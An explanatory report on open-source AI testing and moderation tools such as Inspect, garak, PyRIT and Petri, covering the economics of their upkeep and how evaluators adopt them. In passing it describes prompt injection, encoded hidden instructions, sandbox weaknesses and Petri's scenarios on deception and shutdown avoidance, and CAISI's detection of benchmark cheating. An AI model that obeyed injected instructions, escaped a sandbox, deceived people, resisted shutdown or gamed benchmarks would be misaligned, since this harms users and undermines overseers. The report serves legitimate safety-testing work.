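# Open-Source Security and Safety Tools for AI: Adoption, Governance and Upkeep

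## What open-source safety tools for AI are and how they work

Open-source safety tools for AI are programs that test AI models, filter their inputs and outputs, or help online services deal with harmful content. Anyone may read, run, change and share them. A government institute might use one to find out whether a new model can break into a computer, while a chat service might use another to decide which messages a human moderator should see first. Government bodies, nonprofits and companies publish these tools, and some of the companies also build models that the tools test.

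### Code, licences and packages

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers carry out. Companies that sell software usually keep it private, but an open-source project publishes it with a licence, a legal notice setting out what anyone may do with it. Most of the tools described below use one of two permissive licences, MIT or Apache 2.0, which both allow commercial use. *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, an announcement by ROOST, a nonprofit that publishes software for online platforms, explains that the Apache licence lets any organisation run the tool free of charge on its own machines, inspect it, adapt it and send improvements back.

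Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but only its maintainers have the authority to accept changes and publish releases. Anyone who dislikes their decision can start a fork, a separate copy that develops on its own from then on. The original project is then "upstream" of the copy. A fork may not be allowed to use the original's name. Under the terms on the package page for Microsoft's *PyRIT*, a toolkit for deliberately attacking AI systems, modified versions may not use Microsoft's trademarks in a way that implies its sponsorship. A company can also end up with an upstream for a tool it created. The chat company Discord wrote Osprey for its own moderators and gave it to ROOST, then took ROOST's reworked version back into its own platform.

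Most users install these tools as packages, which are bundles of code with a name and a version number, from a public index such as PyPI, which serves the programming language Python. The command `pip install inspect-ai` fetches the British government's software for testing models, along with its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. The dependencies listed for *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, a collection of ready-made tests, include a small library for retrying failed requests and two libraries from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Those packages have their own maintainers, so a person who installs one tool also relies on people they have never heard of. According to a notice on its package pages, PyPI distributes packages but does not audit them.

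### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as an AI system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper draws an analogy with message transmission. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, lets the receiver detect whether noise has garbled the text. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a model that gives a sincere patient wrong medical advice has a safety problem, while a company whose model a thief can copy has a security problem.

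A single incident often involves both security and safety. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model then follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. That is a security attack, but it may lead the model to give dangerous advice to an ordinary user, which is a safety problem. The terms are also used loosely. As Lin and colleagues point out, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. The tools are mostly not divided along these lines either. Microsoft, for example, offers PyRIT for "security and safety weaknesses".

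The distinction also matters when interpreting a result. A fixed list of questions can give a fair idea of how often a model fails with ordinary users, provided the questions resemble theirs. It is much weaker evidence that the model will withstand an attacker, who can read the same public list and try something else.

### The main kinds of tool

An evaluation framework is software that runs tests on models, scores the answers and records what happened. The most important example here is *Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and connects to over 20 model providers. Inspect is developing quickly and is not finished. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September under the MIT licence, is still labelled "beta". The institute lists add-ons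 from other organisations, including Hugging Face, the AI company Groq and the research group Transluce.

Red-teaming tools attack a model or an application to find out how it fails. The scanner described in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 "probes", each of which sends prompts designed to cause one type of failure, such as leaked data or an invented fact. A matching "detector" then checks the replies. garak requests five replies per prompt by default, because a model can refuse once and comply the next time, and it reports how many of the total were acceptable. In one sample run that hides instructions in text encodings, an early ChatGPT model obeyed many more of them than an older, weaker model did, presumably because a model must decode an instruction before it can obey it.

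PyRIT does similar work but focuses more on multi-turn attacks that adapt to the replies, and it has a graphical interface for human testers. Promptfoo is for developers who build applications on somebody else's model. They can use it to compare models side by side, scan for vulnerabilities and repeat the checks automatically whenever the application's code changes. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and is still under an MIT licence.

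Auditing agents use a model to do the testing. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents one such tool, Petri, which runs on Inspect. A user supplies a "seed", a paragraph that describes a situation, such as a person in a manic episode who wants encouragement. An auditor model invents the user, writes the background instructions and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. Petri has over 170 built-in seeds, and a full run takes a few hours and costs a noticeable sum in model provider fees. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Petri in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs.

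The tools described so far find problems before or between deployments. A safety classifier works during use, labelling content as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. Traditional classifiers are not given the policy itself. They learn from thousands of examples labelled by people, so they must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes both the policy and the content as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning through every post takes time and computing power. For some launches, its in-house version of the system used up to 16% of total compute. The usual way to reduce this load is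 to have a small, fast classifier pick out suspicious items and send only those to the reasoning model.

Moderation systems determine what happens after a verdict. Osprey is a rules engine and investigation tool that a platform's staff use to write rules about behaviour on the service and to trace coordinated abuse. Its companion, ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, manages human review. It routes flagged items to the right reviewer with the context they need, then records the decision and carries it out. It can also file reports of child sexual abuse material with the American clearing house for such reports. Coop grew out of a commercial product from a company called Cove, whose technology ROOST (2025) bought in order to publish it. Neither system is specific to AI, but both belong in this family because the same platforms now have to moderate chatbots and machine-made media along with ordinary posts.

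### One test, step by step

A capture-the-flag exercise from Inspect's tutorial shows how the parts of an evaluation work together. The model has to find a secret string, called the flag, on a Linux computer.

The *dataset* supplies the task. Each entry, called a sample, has an input and a target. Here the input is the text of the challenge and the target is the correct flag. The sample also includes some files to place on the computer.

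The *solver* produces an answer. For a quiz, the solver can send the question to the model and collect the reply. This exercise needs an agent, a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats. The tutorial gives the agent two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code, and allows it three submissions and 30 messages.

Commands written by a model may do damage, so they run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that Inspect usually creates with the container software Docker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* describes the limits of this isolation. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. The code of the agent, the tools and the scorer also runs outside, except for work they explicitly pass to the sandbox. The standard configuration blocks the container's internet access. But a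 custom configuration replaces the standard one entirely, and Docker allows internet access by default unless the tester repeats the line that blocks the network. The institute also cautions that a capable model may gain full administrator rights inside its container, so an ordinary user account is no real barrier. Testers who want stronger isolation can use virtual machines through an add-on.

The *scorer* marks the result. For the flag, it only checks whether the correct string appears in the submission. Open questions are harder to score because a good answer may share few words with the target. For example, another exercise in the tutorial is about how to store passwords securely, and its target is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". For such questions, Inspect uses a judge model to decide whether the answer matches the target. By default, the judge is the model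 being tested, which is convenient for a first trial but a poor choice for a published score.

The last component is the *log*. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, it holds the task, the model, the settings, and each sample's input, output, target and score. By default, it also keeps the raw requests to the model's provider and the raw responses, but only for the first few calls and for errors; a tester can set it to keep them all. If someone later corrects a score with the editing function, the old value stays in the file with the editor's name and reason. This helps honest users track changes, but it does not prevent tampering, because the log is an ordinary file that its owner can rewrite by other means.

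### What a user can read and what stays closed

In a run like this, an outsider with the published files can read the framework, the agent's loop, the scoring rule, the log and, if the dataset is public, the questions. They often cannot inspect the model itself, because most leading models run on their makers' computers. Testers reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text with an access key and get text back.

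Testers cannot see what happens between a request to a closed model and its response. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) observes that most closed models come with safety measures built into the service, such as filters on input and output or a step that rewrites the prompt. A refusal may therefore come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and even a complete log of requests and responses may not show which. The paper also notes that some APIs withhold the probabilities behind an answer, which rules out certain standard measures of accuracy. Petri's documentation warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, which puts testers at risk because safety tests consist of such requests.

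An auditing agent adds more closed components. The sample command in Petri's documentation uses Anthropic models as auditor and judge and an OpenAI model as target. Anyone can inspect the seeds, rubric and transcript, but the three models that produce and grade the conversation are run by two companies. Promptfoo's assurance that prompts never leave the user's machine also needs caution, because testing a hosted model requires sending the prompt to its host.

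The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Inspect and garak can both run such models locally, where no provider can change the model or add a filter without notice. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are open-weight, released under Apache 2.0 and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), a separate usage policy. Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters, as a programmer can with the source code of a scoring rule, so users of an open classifier have to test it as well.

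Whether these tools reduce harm depends on adoption, trust and upkeep, none of which an open-source licence guarantees. Large firms have to use the tools, but they can build their own privately instead, as OpenAI did with the forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard and Discord did with the first version of Osprey. Users need reasons to trust both the code they install and the scores it produces. Someone also has to keep the software working as models, providers and attacks change, even though anyone can use it without paying and without leaving less for others, which makes it roughly what economists call a public good.

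## Why firms that share a tool tend to underpay for it

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning the supplier cannot easily keep out people who have not paid. Agrawal (2006), in *If Open Source Code Is a Public Good*, applied both tests to software. All code is non-rival, because any number of people can run a copy at once. But the owner of commercial code can charge a fee or keep the source secret, so Agrawal counts code as a public good only if it has an open-source licence.

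Users of a safety tool depend on more than its code, however. When a maintainer spends an hour on one lab's bug, no other user gets that hour. Each user also pays the model fees or computing costs of its own test runs. A project can limit support, hosted results and early notice of vulnerabilities to paying members. Economists call such services club goods because members share them and can keep them from outsiders.

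*Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mixture in open AI models. Its analogy is a library whose books are free to all but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. The books are a public good, but in practice access to their contents is not. An auditing agent such as Petri has the same problem, since anyone can download it but a full run needs paid access to several models.

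### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose five companies use the same red-teaming tool, and a change in a model provider's API breaks it. Any one of them could pay an engineer to repair it for all five. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation as a game. There are n firms, and each gains b if at least one of them pays a cost c. Since c is less than b, each firm would rather pay than go without the repair. But it would do better if another firm paid, because it would then gain b instead of b − c.

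A firm does best to pay only if it expects no other firm to. The game therefore has n stable outcomes in which exactly one firm pays. But each firm prefers that another firm pay, and as Diekmann (1993) noted, players usually cannot reach any of the n outcomes without coordination.

If identical firms decide separately, the natural solution is that each abstains with the same probability, q. This can only be stable if paying and abstaining are worth the same to a firm, since otherwise it would always choose the better one. Paying gives it b − c for certain. Abstaining gives it b unless all n − 1 others abstain as well, which happens with probability q^(n−1). So:

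b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n firms abstain is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The probability represents what a firm cannot know about the others, such as whether their engineers have a free week. It does not mean that firms set their budgets at random. The table shows the results for a repair that costs $20,000 and is worth $100,000 to each firm, so c/b is 0.2.

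| Number of firms | Each firm abstains | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | Two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 66.9% | 13.4% | 33.1% | 53.5% |
| 20 | 91.9% | 18.4% | 32.5% | 49.1% |

The repair becomes less likely as the group grows, though the risk that nobody pays never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here. Two or more firms often pay for the same repair, which is more common than nobody paying. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, considered a version in which the group picks just one of its volunteers to do the work. Larger groups are still more likely to end up with no volunteer in that version.

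In this equilibrium, sharing the tool saves a firm nothing on average. Its expected gain is b − c, or $80,000, the same as if it had no partners and paid for the repair itself. Five firms that agreed on a single payer would gain $480,000 in total instead of $400,000. Tools also break repeatedly, and if the five firms faced one such repair a month and decided afresh each time, there would be an 82% chance that at least one repair went undone in a year.

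### Unequal firms, communication and repeated dealings

Real firms differ in size, can talk to each other and often deal with each other for years. The economist Mancur Olson observed in the 1960s that a group can get its public good without cooperation if one member gains enough from it to pay the full cost. Suppose that the $20,000 repair is worth $100,000 to one company and $10,000 to each of the other four. The large company pays for the repair itself because it knows that none of the others would pay $20,000 for it.

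Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. In the volunteer's dilemma, every firm gains enough to do so, but each can hope that another will. A tool with one dominant user may therefore be more likely to get funded than a tool with three users who could each pay for it.

The firm that could support a shared tool at the lowest cost will not necessarily be the one that does. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace studied unequal players who keep revising their choices, usually but not always for the better. They found that the long-run volunteer may be a player for whom volunteering is relatively costly. Companies could therefore rely for years on a small nonprofit for work that any of them could do more easily.

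Communication helps if firms use it to agree on who pays, but a firm can also use it to avoid paying. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) analyses two agents whose combined effort keeps a system working. If one agent chooses its effort first and the other can see that choice, the system is never more reliable than when they choose simultaneously, and may be less reliable. This is because the agent who values reliability more can commit to doing nothing, leaving the work to the other, who will do less of it.

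Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can take turns paying for a shared tool, but they need some way to penalise a firm that skips its turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup that pays for everyone cannot punish free riders by stopping payment without hurting itself. A project can avoid this problem by offering club goods, such as support or early vulnerability notices, which it can withhold from a firm that does not pay while the code goes on working for everyone.

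Large AI companies can best afford to support a shared tool, but they may have the least reason to, because they can build a private one instead. The basic game leaves out this option. No firm will value a shared repair at more than its own substitute would cost. If a private version costs $25,000, the benefit of a shared repair falls to $25,000 and c/b rises to 0.8. With five firms, the chance that nobody pays for the shared version then rises from 13.4% to 76%.

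### Why open-source code gets written anyway

Johnson's *Open Source Software* (2002) models programmers who each decide whether to write an improvement that will then be free to all. In Agrawal's summary, a programmer with private value v and private cost c writes the code only if v − c is greater than πv, where π is the chance that someone else will write it anyway. With the figures used above, a firm would pay only if it thought that chance was below 80%.

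The people in Johnson's model have different costs and needs, and this changes the effect of group size. Maurer and Scotchmer (2006), in their economic survey *Open Source Software*, report Johnson's finding that adding a programmer typically makes the code more likely to appear, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who needs the feature badly or can write it easily. But the number who contribute approaches a limit as the group grows, so a rising share of users free-ride. Total effort also stays below the best level for the group, because nobody counts the benefit to others. Johnson's model probably suits a feature that a few users badly want, while Diekmann's probably suits a chore that several similar firms would each rather leave to the others.

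Agrawal was more optimistic than Johnson. He argued that free riding can even help, because it prevents people from writing the same program twice. He thought the supply of open-source software was nearly efficient, partly because small projects do get written and programmers had not asked governments for stronger incentives. This is weak evidence, because nobody can count the useful programs that were never written. One of Johnson's aims was to explain why such programs go unwritten.

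Splitting a project into modules can make it more likely to get built. Suppose a testing tool needs a sandbox and a connector to model providers, and the finished tool is worth $60,000 to each of two firms. The first firm can write the connector for $20,000 but would need $100,000 for the sandbox, and the second has the opposite costs. Neither would build the whole tool alone for $120,000, but each would build its cheaper module if it trusted the other to do the same. However, a module that nobody finds cheap or interesting may not get built, and the tool may be useless without it.

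Lower programming costs do not always solve the problem. *Development Costs and Open Source Software* (Xu, 2002) considers programmers who know each other's costs but not how much the others value the result. Under some conditions, a programmer with lower costs has less incentive to write the code. This possibility matters more now that AI coding agents can greatly speed up work on small open-source projects, as Tan and colleagues describe.

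Companies do pay for a lot of open-source work. In one early survey cited by Maurer and Scotchmer, 54% of respondents had been paid for it. The main commercial reason is that these companies sell something else that becomes more valuable when the free software improves. NVIDIA, which publishes the scanner garak, sells the chips that run AI models, and OpenAI, which owns Promptfoo, sells access to models. Both plausibly gain if customers can check an application and feel confident enough to launch it. Maurer and Scotchmer add that firms share less when they compete closely, so a lab may support a common test runner but keep its best attacks private.

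Individual programmers also contribute because they enjoy it or want to build a reputation, but these motives are stronger for writing new and clever code than for writing documentation, reporting bugs or keeping old versions working. Maurer and Scotchmer cite an estimate that testing, debugging and maintenance make up 82% of the cost of software.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Firms can put more or less effort into most of the work on a tool, although a repair is either made or not. In Varian's model, each agent chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and receives a value v if the system works. The probability that it works can depend on the sum of the agents' efforts ("total effort"), the lowest effort ("weakest link") or the highest ("best shot").

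How well a large collection of tests is maintained depends mainly on total effort. Each hour spent fixing a broken dataset link or an outdated scoring rule helps, whoever spends it. In Varian's equilibrium, the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work. If the agents are identical, total effort does not rise as more join, although the ideal amount does.

This gap can be large. Suppose that an hour of upkeep costs $100 and that each firm's monthly benefit in dollars is 1,000 times the square root of the total hours spent. A firm acting alone would stop at 25 hours, because one more hour would bring it less than $100. Four firms acting together would count the benefit to all of them and pay for 400 hours. Without an agreement, the four would still pay for only 25 hours in total, so a collection like Inspect Evals needs a budget that does not depend on what each user would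 choose to pay on its own.

Package security is closer to the weakest-link case. An attacker who takes over one of the packages that Inspect Evals depends on may reach every user who installs the update, even if the other packages are well secured. In Varian's model, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. Adding agents with varied costs makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds security expensive or unrewarding. Real software is not quite this fragile, since a sandbox or a delay before updating can limit the damage.

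Varian also considers an attacker. If the defender's cost is low relative to what it stands to lose, it can do just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has the better ratio of cost to benefit, the defender must spend all it can and the attacker keeps trying. The maintainer of a small package used inside AI companies may be in the second position, because the maintainer has little personal stake in the package, while a thief could gain access to all of those companies.

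For weakest-link problems, Varian recommends a legal standard of care, with liability for those who fall below it. That standard is hard to apply to unpaid programmers, whose licences may shield them from liability. A richer user can instead pay to strengthen the weak package, as happened with the $12.5 million in grants for open-source security. But each rich user may wait for another to pay, which brings back the volunteer's dilemma.

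Building a first evaluation framework is a best-shot task, because once one good framework exists, a second and slightly worse one adds little. The work therefore falls to whoever has the most to gain relative to the cost. The UK AI Security Institute was a natural candidate, as a public body that needed to test models from many companies. The framework may still fall short of the ideal, since its builder has reason to improve it only until it meets the builder's own needs. Once other people rely on it, it also needs continual upkeep and secure dependencies, and the founder's initial generosity does not guarantee funding for that work.

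### What open-source software is worth

The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of open source to companies in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), using data from the end of 2020 on which packages companies and websites used. Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* that they first applied a standard formula for programming costs and found that rewriting the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiplied each package's cost by the number of companies using it, which gave $8.8 trillion. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so by this estimate they would have needed to spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

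The larger figure depends on an unlikely scenario in which every company rewrites every package for itself. Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, objects that if open source vanished, other firms would sell replacements. An appendix to the study estimates the value in that case at only $177 million. That figure is also hard to accept as a measure of the total benefit, since it is far below the cost of writing the code even once.

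*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), a summary of the research, gives estimates of the value of open-source software that range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion even within the main method. The Linux Foundation, which sponsored the study, also promotes open-source software. The estimates do not directly measure the value of AI safety tools, most of which did not exist in 2020.

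The $4.15 billion figure is still useful because it suggests that the cost of writing shared code is small when spread over all the companies that use it. It doesn't show that any one company gains enough from a given package to pay for it, or that anyone will pay for upkeep, since it covers only the cost of rewriting the code once. About 3,000 programmers produced code that accounts for 96% of the $8.8 trillion, so a great many firms depend on a few people's willingness to continue.

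### Do shared tools mainly enrich closed AI companies?

Some critics worry more about who profits from shared tools than about how much money goes into them. Tan and colleagues argue that the value of evaluations, datasets and other tools made by volunteers often goes to large companies that sell closed models. Contributors may think they are building common infrastructure when they are helping to concentrate power. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that dominant firms can use selective openness to entrench themselves while extracting value from a community's work.

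The concern also applies to safety tools. A volunteer who publishes a good test of whether models give dangerous advice makes it available to every AI company. A company can run the test on an unreleased model, keep the results to itself and train a better product. Most of these tools have permissive licences, which also let the company keep its improvements to the test private. A stricter licence would probably change little. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that even the GPL requires those who distribute modified code to share the source only with their customers. A lab that uses a modified tool only in-house would therefore not have to share its changes.

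A public good can benefit some users much more than others. Suppose a test costs $20,000 to write and is worth $1 million to a closed AI company and $50,000 to universities and regulators. It is worth writing for the universities and regulators alone, and the company's use takes nothing away from them. Some of the public benefit of safety tools depends on closed companies using them, because people who have never heard of a test are better off if a company uses it to fix a dangerous fault before release.

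This reply is weaker if a company's gain harms other people. Free tests might help a dominant firm drive out open competitors or advertise a safety record that no outsider can check. Tan and colleagues do not show that this has happened with testing tools. In their most detailed example, open-source developers use cheap subscriptions to closed coding agents, and their prompts and corrections become valuable data for the companies that sell the agents.

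Unequal gains may also reduce the number of volunteers. Some social psychologists predict that people lose motivation to contribute when they see others profiting from their work. Maurer and Scotchmer found little evidence either way, and any effect should be smaller in projects with salaried staff.

Tan and colleagues want governments and other public institutions to fund and run more of the infrastructure for open AI. They accept that public bodies can be inefficient or influenced by private interests, but point to successes such as GPS and the internet. Inspect already partly follows this approach because a government institute develops it with a nonprofit. With public funding, its upkeep does not have to wait for a company to volunteer. Closed AI companies could still gain the most, because they can use Inspect for free like everyone else.

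## How AI developers and evaluators adopt shared testing tools

"Using" an open-source testing tool can mean that one researcher tried it for an afternoon or that a company relies on it to decide whether a model is safe to release. The difference matters to the argument that these tools are a public good, because people who don't use them benefit only if someone who controls a model acts on the results.

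### Four levels of adoption

Adoption has roughly four levels, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | A researcher installs the tool and runs a test | Downloads, or a paper that reports the experiment |
| Team standard | A team builds its new tests on the tool | A statement from the team, or published code that depends on the tool |
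| Published assessment | Results from the tool appear in a report on a named model | The report, if it names the tool |
| Release decision | A different result would have changed whether or how the developer released the model | A rule fixed in advance, or an account of a launch that a result changed |

Most of the figures that projects advertise are evidence that people have tried a tool. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing language models that control robots, and reports that the framework was downloaded nearly 100,000 times in its first three months. Download counts don't distinguish robotics companies from students, and automated systems often download a package again every time they check a piece of code. Stars, which people click to bookmark a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, can understate use. Hawk had only 52 stars, although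 METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, runs its evaluations on it.

Contributor counts are slightly better evidence, since a contributor has at least read some of the code and changed it. Inspect had just over 50 contributors in late 2024, when its creator, JJ Allaire, introduced a companion collection of ready-made tests in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. By June 2026 it had more than 240, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and the collection had grown from dozens of evaluations to more than 200. But someone who corrected one line counts as much as someone who wrote the sandboxing code, and no contributor count can show that anyone ran Inspect on an unreleased model.

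Some important uses leave no public trace. Arcadia Impact, which managed Inspect Evals in 2025, told potential funders that evaluators run its tests before a testing exercise to check that their own systems work with a new model, and during one to double-check surprising results. Those runs can affect a published assessment without appearing in it, so a report that mentions no open tool is weak evidence that nobody used one.

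### Why Apollo Research dropped its own framework

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception and similar behaviour, wrote a lightweight framework for its own needs and ran tens of thousands of samples on it. It replaced that framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and explains why in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

Apollo saw four advantages in switching to Inspect. Evaluators all face the same engineering problems, such as running tests at scale and isolating agents securely, so it made sense to solve them once. Tests would also be easier to share, which mattered because Apollo had found it painful to move its tests into a partner's framework. Teams with a common framework could discuss methods and compare code more easily. Apollo also believed the field needed good tools that anyone could use, and that Apollo could help build them by contributing to Inspect.

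It also listed four drawbacks. Apollo would lose control over basic design choices. For example, its own framework prioritized type safety, which catches certain programming errors before the code runs, and Inspect did not. A general tool would be more complex than a narrow one and might take longer to debug. New features would probably arrive more slowly, because outside maintainers might have other priorities. Moving the existing tests over might also take weeks and introduce new bugs.

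The maintainers' behaviour during the trial strongly influenced Apollo's decision about whether to move to Inspect. They often gave good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and they built many of the features Apollo requested by the next morning. Apollo also felt that they took its objections to the design seriously. This helped address the worries about control, complexity and delay, which all depend on how maintainers treat a user who wants something different. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build, which made spending some weeks moving code seem reasonable.

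Apollo's reasons also show why adoption can spread even where upkeep suffers from free riding. It called Inspect a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Tests are easier to exchange when everyone writes them in the same format, so each new user makes the tool more valuable to the rest. At least once adoption is under way, a firm has no reason to wait for others to adopt first. Users who contribute nothing else may still report bugs. An engineer at the UK institute wrote in Arcadia Impact's proposal that reports from Inspect Evals users had helped guide the development of Inspect itself.

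Apollo's experience may be hard to repeat, however. It was a heavy user with needs close to the institute's own, and it started using the software when the project was much smaller. A newcomer in 2026 has to share the maintainers' time with many more people. Apollo was also relying on a particular team, which it expected to maintain the software for at least a few years, but an open-source licence does not oblige maintainers to keep answering questions by the next morning.

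### METR changes its measuring instrument

METR faced a similar choice, except that Vivaria, the framework it had developed in-house in 2023, was already open source. According to METR's *Vivaria*, the organisation is now moving to Inspect, has slowed work on new Vivaria features and recommends Inspect for new projects. This fits the best-shot model, in which a second framework adds little once a good one exists. METR could stop duplicating basic functions and spend its engineers' time on what Inspect lacked.

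Hawk lets METR run large numbers of demanding tests in the cloud, a capability Inspect lacked for METR's purposes. According to AI Engineer's *METR*, Hawk runs Inspect tasks on Amazon's cloud service and manages the isolated environments, access credentials, logs and results. A METR engineer quoted by UK AISI called Inspect "absolutely central" to the organisation's evaluations and said that METR contributes code to it.

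According to METR's documentation for Hawk, its own deployments use lightly patched forks of Inspect, while people who install Hawk from the public package index get the upstream version. METR considers the upstream version fine for normal use, and anyone who wants to match METR's version exactly can install from source.

Changing frameworks is more awkward for an organisation that publishes a long-running series of measurements. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks and switched to Inspect at the same time. To isolate the framework's effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both the old framework and Inspect.

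Some estimates fell and others rose. OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes under Vivaria to 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences are well within the uncertainty, which is huge for the stronger models. The Inspect estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 270 minutes, with an interval from 106 to 1,258. But when METR compared scores task by task, o3 and the older GPT-4o did better under Vivaria by a statistically significant margin. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the prompts and agent code surrounding those models had affected their performance. On the new set of tasks, the three models that METR tested with both tools scored almost the same under each.

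METR concluded that switching to Inspect accounted for a fairly small share of the changes in its estimates, and the figures support that. But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and partly because the oldest would have needed significant changes to the agent code. An evaluator with years of published results loses some continuity when it adopts the common standard, and that may keep other evaluators on private frameworks even if they think Inspect is better.

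### The American government's evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, also uses Inspect as its standard framework for running evaluations (CAISI, 2025). It used Inspect to build a system that looks for cheating. Several reviewer models read the record of each test alongside a list of known tricks for that benchmark. They give each suspected trick a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the system combines their verdicts. CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for its staff to read every record.

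CAISI has also used Inspect in its published assessments. For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI ran the agent tests with an agent that comes with Inspect. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI combined a public testing framework with some tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and these tests, rather than the framework, exposed the difference between the models. One was PortBench, a private exercise in rewriting software in another programming language, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

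Using a shared runner such as Inspect does not guarantee comparable scores either. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suspects this is due to differences in the instructions to the model, the agent code and the amount of text the model may process.

CAISI has also reused at least one ready-made test. Michael Schmatz, an engineer at the UK institute, wrote in Arcadia Impact's proposal that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the public copy in Inspect Evals. CAISI later published an assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which the model scored 40 on Cybench and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Code from a shared British repository therefore probably contributed to an American government report on a Chinese model.

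In September 2025, Arcadia Impact collected detailed feedback from six staff at the UK institute and two at CAISI. Some users did not trust the implementations in the collection and ran their own quality checks before relying on them. Each institution then repeats work that a shared library is meant to save. Arcadia Impact reported the feedback in a funding proposal, so it had a reason to emphasize problems, but it also had a reason not to make its own product look bad.

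### Petri's first results

Inspect is a general framework, so an organisation that adopts it still has to decide what to test. Petri comes with scenarios and a scoring method, which means a company that adopts it also adopts some of its makers' ideas about what counts as bad behaviour.

In a Petri audit, an auditor model tests a target model and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor plays the user, and it can also invent tools for the target and make up the results when the target calls them. If the target searches a company's email, for example, the messages it finds may be text the auditor has just written. The auditor can also write part of the target's response to test whether the target continues in the same way. The judge's scores let researchers read the worst transcripts first. Anthropic built Petri because manual testing requires researchers to construct each environment,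 run the models and read the transcripts themselves.

For the launch in October 2025, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. The seeds covered deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests, attempts to avoid shutdown and other behaviours. Overall scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, ranged from roughly 0.15 to 0.44. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

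Anthropic's model came first in a test that Anthropic designed. The result could still be right, and others can check it because the tool is public, but such a small margin should not convince doubters. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and noted that 111 scenarios leave out many unusual cases and that current models are limited as auditors.

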